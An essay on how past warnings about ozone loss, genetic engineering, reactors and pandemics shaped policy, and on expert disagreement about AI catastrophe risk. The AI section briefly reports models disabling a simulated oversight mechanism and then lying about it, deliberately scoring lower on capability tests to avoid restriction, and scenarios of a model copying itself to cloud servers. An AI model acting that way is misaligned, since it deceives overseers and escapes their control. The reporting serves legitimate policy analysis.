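The correct predictions stand out because historians know which ones came true. In 1939 Bohr, whose later predictions were farsighted, said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory. In 1945 the Chicago scientists estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. General Groves, who had led the project to build the bomb, thought it might need twenty. An official choosing between these estimates had good reasons to believe Groves, but the scientists, whom the government had told to keep out of policy, made the better forecast.

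A few people can work out a great deal about a weapon before anyone has used it, including how rivals will respond and how hard it will be to control. It took decades for that understanding to reach American and Soviet leaders, and new leaders had to learn much of it again. They learned a good part of it in crises that could have killed millions, and they survived the Cuban missile crisis partly because submarine commanders without clear orders did not fire.

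## Have other dangers been understood before disaster struck?

Besides nuclear weapons, people have warned in advance about industrial chemicals, genetic engineering, reactors and viruses. In some of these cases, governments acted before anyone was obviously harmed. The table compares six cases using the same questions.

| Danger | Who warned | How long before harm | Who believed it | What event intervened | What followed |
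|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Two chemists, 1974 | 11 years before scientists reported the ozone hole | American consumers early, European governments late | The Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | A treaty in 1987 to halve production, then a phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA | The biologists doing the research, 1971–1974 | No known harm | Most of the field and its funders | None | A voluntary pause, the Asilomar conference of 1975, national safety rules |
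| Three Mile Island, 1979 | An engineer at the manufacturer, 1978 | 13 months | Too few of his colleagues | A similar fault in Ohio, 1977 | American safety reforms, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet reactor specialists, 1983 | Under 3 years | Some designers, who did not fix the fault in time | Three Mile Island | Two treaties within five months |
| Pandemics before COVID-19 | Epidemiologists and expert panels, for decades | Until a few months before | Many governments on paper, fewer in practice | SARS in 2003, influenza in 2009, Ebola in 2014 | Binding rules on reporting outbreaks, patchy preparation |
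| Pandemics after COVID-19 | The same experts | Unknown | Governments and publics disagree | COVID-19 | Amended rules in 2024, an agreement in 2025 without the United States |

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed ideal for refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, worked out that this stability lets CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them up and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer keeps out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

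American consumers believed chemists' warnings about CFCs before most governments did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would give up CFC propellants. Other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and the American government later banned most CFC aerosols. Interest faded in the early 1980s, when National Academy of Sciences reports put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4 per cent, well below earlier estimates. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, stopped funding research on substitutes. It later explained that because the theory predicted only gradual losses, it had "reasoned that there was time" to wait for better science.

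The theory was wrong about the pace. Richard Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect until it passed two parts per billion, when the spring ozone collapsed. In May 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone there had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. In September 1987, 24 countries promised in Montreal to halve their production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999, as Time reported in *A Breath of Fresh Air*.

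In March 1985, two months before the public heard of the ozone hole, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but set no limits. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a paper that draws on Benedick's history, the United States and its allies also secured a resolution there that made 1987 the target for a binding protocol. This complicates the usual account, repeated in IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, that the hole spurred governments into the Montreal Protocol. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that changed technology policy, lists the Vienna Convention among the hole's results, which cannot be right. Maxwell and Briscoe make a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that the frightening image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend never could have, even while scientists were still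 arguing about the cause.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked laboratories everywhere to put off the riskiest work. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those judged more dangerous, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules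 in 1976 and began to relax them two years later, as the work turned out to be safer than many had feared.

These biologists acted without a disaster or even a near miss to prompt them, but they had advantages that few other groups have. They were a small community, a handful of public agencies paid for most of their work, and they were giving up only some experiments for several months. Many also hoped to keep legislators out, and although Congress considered several bills in 1977, it passed none.

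The participants' understanding of the danger had a large gap. They had thought hard about accidents, but at the conference they did not discuss what a rival state would do with their discovery. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended, while their government was secretly building up an enormous weapons programme that would use the new genetic techniques.

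### Two reactor accidents

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no serious damage. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, warned his colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company did not pass his warning on to the plants in time. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

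The accident released too little radiation for anyone to measure its effect on health. Even so, American regulators reformed training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. AI Impacts adds that safety rules were already tightening and utilities had cancelled many planned plants before the accident, so it probably reinforced a trend more than it started one. Governments abroad studied the lessons but signed no treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear power, published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on how countries should warn and help each other after a release of radiation.

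During tests in Lithuania in 1983, Soviet specialists found that reactors of one Soviet design could briefly gain power when operators lowered the control rods to shut them down. Nobody had corrected the fault by 26 April 1986, when one of these reactors exploded at Chernobyl and spread fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation before Moscow admitted the accident. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. Both drew heavily on existing IAEA guidelines.

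Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, credits Chernobyl with forcing cooperation that Cold War tensions had blocked. This is fair, but the treaties required little, and in Nye's terms the response was simple learning. Governments had to tell their neighbours about a dangerous release and could ask for help, but they did not have to build safer reactors. A convention on nuclear safety came only in 1994.

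### Pandemics

Few dangers have drawn more warnings than a pandemic. SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, led governments to finish a long-delayed revision of the International Health Regulations, which now require them to report serious outbreaks. After the World Health Organization was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, experts again called for better preparation. In September 2019 an international panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

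COVID-19 appeared within months. Chatham House cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths and describes many governments as ill-prepared and slow. Some governments had learned from experience. MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the country then changed its laws so that laboratories could introduce tests quickly in an emergency. Early in 2020, South Korea was testing on a large scale and the United States was not. Officials in both countries had known that a pandemic was possible, but South Korean officials had recently had to answer for failing to contain an outbreak.

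In May 2025 WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement. The United States, which had announced it was leaving the organisation, took no part. Negotiators left the hardest question to a later annex: how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines companies develop from them. Chatham House judges that much of the agreement's guidance is missing or non-binding.

### How an event opens a policy window

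A warning may have no effect for years and then lead to a law within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly independent streams: the problems that officials have noticed, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens and large changes can pass, but it soon closes because attention moves on or opponents regroup. While it is open, somebody has to connect the streams. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, and they have often spent years looking for a problem that their proposal could solve. The proposal that passes may therefore be the one that was ready, even if it is not the best answer to the problem.

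Reagan's decision on ozone fits this account. Early in 1987 Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies in the administration questioned the science and opposed cutting CFCs by half. In May the Council of Economic Advisers calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 990,000 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs, and that a further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. By 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency supported. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) also credits Secretary of State George Shultz, who worked behind the scenes for the treaty, and notes that the Iran-Contra hearings weakened conservatives in the administration that month.

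The Council's economists were initially sceptical of regulation but changed their minds after examining the data, without a disaster to prompt them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI policy draw on this kind of evidence, including modelling, simulation and historical comparison, as well as on harms already observed.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that falls mainly on one place or group. His definition also requires that the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials and lobbies cannot prepare their account before everyone else hears about it. Groups that already wanted change gain an argument and new supporters, and groups that prefer the existing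 policy try to play the event down.

Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes and hurricanes. An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and safer building. Hurricanes did at least as much damage, but no comparable community drew lessons from them, and Congress talked mostly about relief. On this evidence, the policy that follows a disaster may depend as much on whether interested experts have prepared for it as on the size of the disaster.

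### Does a warning shot need five conditions?

Some people who work on AI governance expect that a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that people take as proof that a catastrophe is possible, would bring rival governments together. Others claim, more cautiously, that warning shots lead to international agreements only where five things already exist: capable institutions, clear attribution of the cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned interests and ready solutions. A single agreement reached without one of the five is enough to refute this claim. The Montreal Protocol lacked at least two, though supporters of the claim often present it as a model case.

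The cause of the ozone hole was not yet clear when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick told the Senate that, throughout the negotiations, the case for controlling CFCs rested on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements had not shown a statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly that might have had natural causes. An international panel established that CFCs were responsible only in March 1988, six months after the signing.

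Solutions were not ready either. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, says that the crucial advances in substitutes all came after governments had agreed to the 50 per cent cut, and that the threat of regulation drove companies to make them. Dialogue Earth disagrees, arguing that existing substitutes made political action easier. It points out that DuPont identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Both can be partly right, since chemists had known for years which molecules might work. But companies still had to turn those molecules into products, and in March 1988 company officials thought alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

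Interests were not aligned before the negotiations but began to align during them. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and Benedick's team once came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Accounts of DuPont's position differ. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it came out for international limits in 1986 because CFCs had become barely profitable and it expected to sell the substitutes at five to ten times the price. Smith (1998) says DuPont also lobbied for a stronger agreement from 1986 to 1988. Yet Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* records that DuPont's representatives told Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis. In Parson's account, which reconciles most of this evidence, American producers cautiously accepted something like a freeze, protested loudly at a 50 per cent cut, and gave in after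 the scientific findings of March 1988. If Parson is right, the prospect of regulation helped create the common interest that, under the five-condition claim, must come first.

Harm that crosses borders may better explain why some dangers led to treaties. CFCs from any country would thin the ozone layer over every country, and fallout from Chernobyl reached most of Europe, whereas Three Mile Island hurt nobody abroad and led to no treaty. But in 1987 most of the harm from ozone loss was still in the future, and the threat did not persuade everyone. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone loss was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution.

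The evidence is strongest for institutions. The UN Environment Programme convened the ozone talks, and the IAEA had the staff and draft guidelines to produce two treaties in five months. Chatham House describes the opposite case, the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyber attacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. Institutions are not enough on their own, however, as the WHO existed in 2020 but could not make governments share vaccines.

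The Pandemic Agreement is another exception. Governments still dispute where the virus came from, and their interests over vaccines diverged sharply, but most of them adopted it. The agreement was slow and weak, which suggests that the five conditions are better understood as making an agreement easier to reach and stronger. Even this conclusion is tentative, because with five conditions and about as many cases, almost any pattern will seem to fit, especially when whoever judges whether interests were "aligned" already knows that the treaty passed. Chatham House studied different crises, chiefly the financial crisis of 2008, WannaCry and COVID-19, and its list of conditions gives more weight to concentrated authority and to harm that falls on all the major powers equally.

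The ozone case is a reason not to wait until a solution is ready. It may also make restraint look easier than it usually is, since CFC manufacturers still had something else to sell after a ban.

### Is a warning shot a fact or an interpretation?

Sceptics object that people may not recognise a warning shot when they see one, because whether an event counts as a warning is a matter of interpretation. The catastrophe did not happen, so an observer can always decide that the safeguards worked or that the danger was never great. Bert Dunn saw the Davis-Besse incident as a warning, but most of his colleagues saw it as a minor fault. People still disagree about whether the Cuban missile crisis shows that nuclear deterrence is fragile or that it works. Repeated near misses can even make people more confident. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had found damaged rubber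 seals after several earlier flights, and managers came to accept the damage because each shuttle had returned safely.

People also take warnings from events that have little to do with the danger. In the mid-1990s, British scientists linked a fatal human brain disease to beef from cattle with mad cow disease, which had spread through contaminated feed. Genetic modification played no part, but AI Impacts reports that opposition to genetically modified food then rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and that supermarkets removed the products. Europeans had probably learned to distrust officials who told them their food was safe, which was reasonable but wasn't evidence about modified crops.

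The objection is right that no event explains itself, but people can test interpretations, so not all of them are equally good. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole and found high levels of chlorine there, and within months the argument that the hole might be natural had collapsed. People can also say before an event what would change their minds. A government that has written down which test result or accident would lead it to act will find it harder to explain the event away afterwards. The groups in Birkland's study that made use of earthquakes had an explanation ready beforehand. A warning shot probably helps most where many people already partly understand the danger, and least where advocates rely on the event to make the danger clear.

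### The disasters nobody remembers

Every case in the table is famous because something happened, even if it was only a conference, so the cases are a poor guide to how often warnings are right or how often governments listen. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies on hazards such as asbestos and CFCs, found many cases in which authorities ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. But its editors chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so it includes few mistaken warnings. The agency also acknowledged that most contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole.

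Governments have sometimes acted on warnings that proved mistaken. In 1976 an unusual influenza virus killed a soldier at an American army base, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people within months. The pandemic never came, several hundred of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder, and the programme became known as an overreaction. It still counts as a success by the questions in the table, because experts warned, leaders believed them and the government acted before the expected harm. The agency's second collection, in 2013, examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and accepted only four as real false alarms, including this one. That is a useful reply to people who think most warnings are hysterical, but it doesn't give the overall rate of false alarms, because the collection started from disputed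 cases and not from all warnings.

Successful prevention can also erase the evidence that it was needed. The European Environment Agency's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act are diffuse and come later. If prevention works, those later costs never appear. Nobody can say whether the precautions that followed Asilomar stopped an epidemic or merely delayed some harmless experiments. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the problem had been a fraud.

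The ozone layer is a rare exception, because scientists can model what would have happened without the treaty. Drollette's *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* quotes the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon as saying that an ozone hole would have covered practically the whole planet by 2050. Even in this case, Farman's *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* attributed the escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

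For a fairer test, researchers could take every serious warning that a national academy or similar body issued in a given decade, record who believed it and what governments did, and only then look up what happened. They would still miss warnings that officials suppressed or scientists never published, but they would count the false alarms and forgotten successes alongside the famous disasters.

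## Do experts agree on what there is to understand about advanced AI?

Officials who ask AI researchers about loss of control find less agreement than there was among chemists studying CFCs in the 1970s. Those chemists disagreed about how much ozone CFCs would destroy, but they largely agreed on how a chlorine atom destroys it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, at 99 per cent. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, puts it at practically zero. Many researchers fall in between. In a survey of thousands of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, roughly 40 per cent gave a catastrophic outcome more than a one in ten chance.

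### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, is the nearest thing to an official scientific summary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the countries listed include China but not the United States.

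According to the report, a loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or permission to run code. Researchers have seen early signs of the ability in laboratories. When they told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, still lost track of long tasks, and Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. They used only evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement predates the AI incidents of 2026.

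Experts disagree much more about what comes next. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about their effects. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but Collingridge expected a technology's effects to eventually become clear. With AI, waiting may help less, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release.

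### Near catastrophe, normal technology or present harm

People who think a catastrophe is near begin their argument with how AI systems are made. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn something they did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A mistake like this would be harder to correct in a very capable system because agents with almost any goal tend to benefit from staying switched on and acquiring resources, which is known as instrumental convergence.

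The rest of the argument is about speed. The length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, AI may soon accelerate AI research itself, and competition discourages companies from pausing to add safeguards. Some people who make this argument work for or run those companies, as their public appeals in 2026 showed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and power companies to adopt AI slowly too, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law often requires caution. They also argue that people decide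 how much power to give an AI system, however capable it is, and can limit that power with audits, monitoring and restricted access. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build advanced AI, because restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few hands.

The evidence on how fast AI is spreading is mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible effect on overall employment. Yet at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025, and people had adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe differs from reorganising a company around it. They would find it harder to answer the objection that a loss of control may not require AI to spread at all. A company could give its most capable model wide access inside its own laboratory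 years before any hospital bought it.

Both men contributed to the International AI Safety Report, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who thinks AI could endanger civilisation. A difference in the evidence they have seen is therefore unlikely to explain why they disagree with him.

Other researchers, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, want governments to deal first with the harm AI does now. Criminals use AI for fraud and to make sexual images of people without their consent, and police have arrested innocent people after faulty face recognition matches. Victims of these harms can testify, and courts can apply remedies. Lawmakers have limited time, and talk of superintelligence may flatter AI companies while distracting from what they are already doing. One respondent to Field's survey wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations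 using AI in unethical ways".

A harm that is already happening is not necessarily larger than a future one, and some measures, such as compulsory incident reporting, would help with both. But priorities affect what officials get to read. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio thought careful analysis would be most valuable there because so much was uncertain.

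### The forecasting tournament and its sequel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 to find out whether discussion would bring experts together. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* revisits the forecasts of the 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers offered prizes for accuracy and hoped the two groups would converge, but their views remained apart.

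The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions decided by mid-2025, so their record does not yet show which group deserves more trust. Both underestimated the pace of AI progress on at least one of those questions. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but leading systems reached that standard in 2025.

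Critics suggested that the superforecasters had not spent long enough on the arguments, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) defines this as a method in which researchers with clashing views jointly design tests of their competing predictions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, many of them recommended by staff at the project's funder. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

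| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
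| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The two groups expected AI to become equally powerful this century and gave fairly similar odds of a terrible outcome over the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people in every respect, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

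Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates. They measured a crux by how far it would move someone's estimate and how likely it was to happen, because we learn little from asking about an astonishing event that almost certainly won't happen. In one example, a sceptic starts at 1 per cent and thinks an event has a one in five chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 3.4 per cent if the event happens and falls to about 0.4 per cent if it doesn't. This would count as a fairly informative question, but the sceptic would still be far from the concerned group either way.

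One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics more, and years without one would reassure the concerned group. But on average, learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. (Bengio and colleagues reported that models still could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.) The sceptics' other leading cruxes were new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's economic effects over the next few years.

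### The institute's 2026 results

The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A legislator who consulted only one expert would therefore still hear a wide range of possibilities, if the expert was candid. The great majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than heads of AI companies predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

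In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, a system had to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The panel may again be underestimating the pace of progress. In April and May, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that would take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

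In its next survey, in May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 was slow, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. In the slow case AI remained a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical work. These figures are not directly comparable with the 12 per cent from 2022, because they come from a different panel and each depends on an assumption about progress.

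The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the experts gave 62 per cent. People who doubt that AI will kill everyone may still expect it to cause a smaller disaster.

### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Field thought that some experts might dismiss the danger of AI because they had never studied it. He sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always turn off, while others saw future AI as an agent that might resist. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

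Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had heard it but knew nothing more, and a third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Only 21 per cent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

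Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, and some of it surely does, but the link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from the fellowship that supported Field's work, knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts.

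Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinions. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so he could easily have missed a small effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor test of an argument.

### Argument, evidence or prior worldview?

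The sceptics in the 2023 project are a better test, because they spent a median of 80 hours on it and could summarise the opposing case well. Their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points, and ignorance of the arguments does not easily explain so small a change. But the institute had chosen them partly for their low estimates in the tournament, where the arguments had already failed to persuade them.

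People change their views more in response to evidence than to argument, though not always towards the opposing view. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because, they said, policymakers and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Between 2025 and 2026, experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their estimates of AI's likely effect on society, but most did so only slightly.

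Differences in prior worldview probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Both observations are true, and no experiment can show which is the right comparison for AI. The groups also disagreed about how much to trust long chains of reasoning. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the conclusion has only about a one in three chance of being right, which is why forecasters distrust such arguments. People who fear AI can answer that the steps are not independent and that several different routes lead to disaster.

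Peers may also influence people's views. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people reasonably treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but conformity would produce much the same result.

### What a legislator can do without judging the technical case

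A legislator cannot settle the matter by counting experts, because people who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers and people at AI companies have money at stake. Credentials do not settle it either, because the two groups in the tournament were equally accurate. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, observes that congressional hearings on AI rely on forecasts that hardly anyone states. A legislator can ask each witness for an estimate and for an event that would change it. If a witness can't name one, evidence could not correct their judgement.

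The numbers still deserve caution. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can assign probabilities only to events they have thought of, and that many of the ways advanced AI could do harm may not have occurred to anyone. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the odds and the cost, so that the people who invent a frightening story do not also decide how likely it is.

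Some decisions depend very little on the estimate. One participant in the 2023 project thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. That is plausible for measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, which a legislator could support at either figure, but much less so for a halt to training larger models, which would be a large sacrifice if the danger turned out to be small.

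*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments build abilities that would be useful in many different crises instead of ranking the crises by likelihood. Britain's risk register ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. For AI, officials might imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the model down. They can answer these questions today without agreeing on how likely the event is.

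In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies a government might choose. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as an illustration. Their method is not neutral between the camps, because they chose four kinds of crisis, including loss of control and AI-assisted biological attack, and most of their scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably start from a different list, as would Gebru and Bender.

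## What do analogies do to the understanding of AI?

Anyone who accepts an analogy for AI also accepts some expectations about how AI will develop and what governments can do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, while some people who fear it compare it to a more intelligent species arriving on a continent. Politicians and heads of AI companies have often preferred the comparison to nuclear technology. Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI.

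### How leaders use analogies

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong described how leaders use historical analogies to define a situation, judge what is at stake and find possible responses. They also use them to judge and justify their options, by asking whether each would work, whether it would be right and what dangers it carries.

Khong's main case was President Johnson's decision in 1965 to send American troops to fight in Vietnam. Many of Johnson's advisers thought of Korea, where the communist North had invaded the South in 1950. If Vietnam was another Korea, the fighting was foreign aggression rather than a civil war, other countries would fall if the United States did nothing, and intervention was just and likely to succeed. But China might also intervene, as it had in Korea when American troops approached its border. Khong argues that this memory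 helps explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing over the heavier attacks that some generals wanted.

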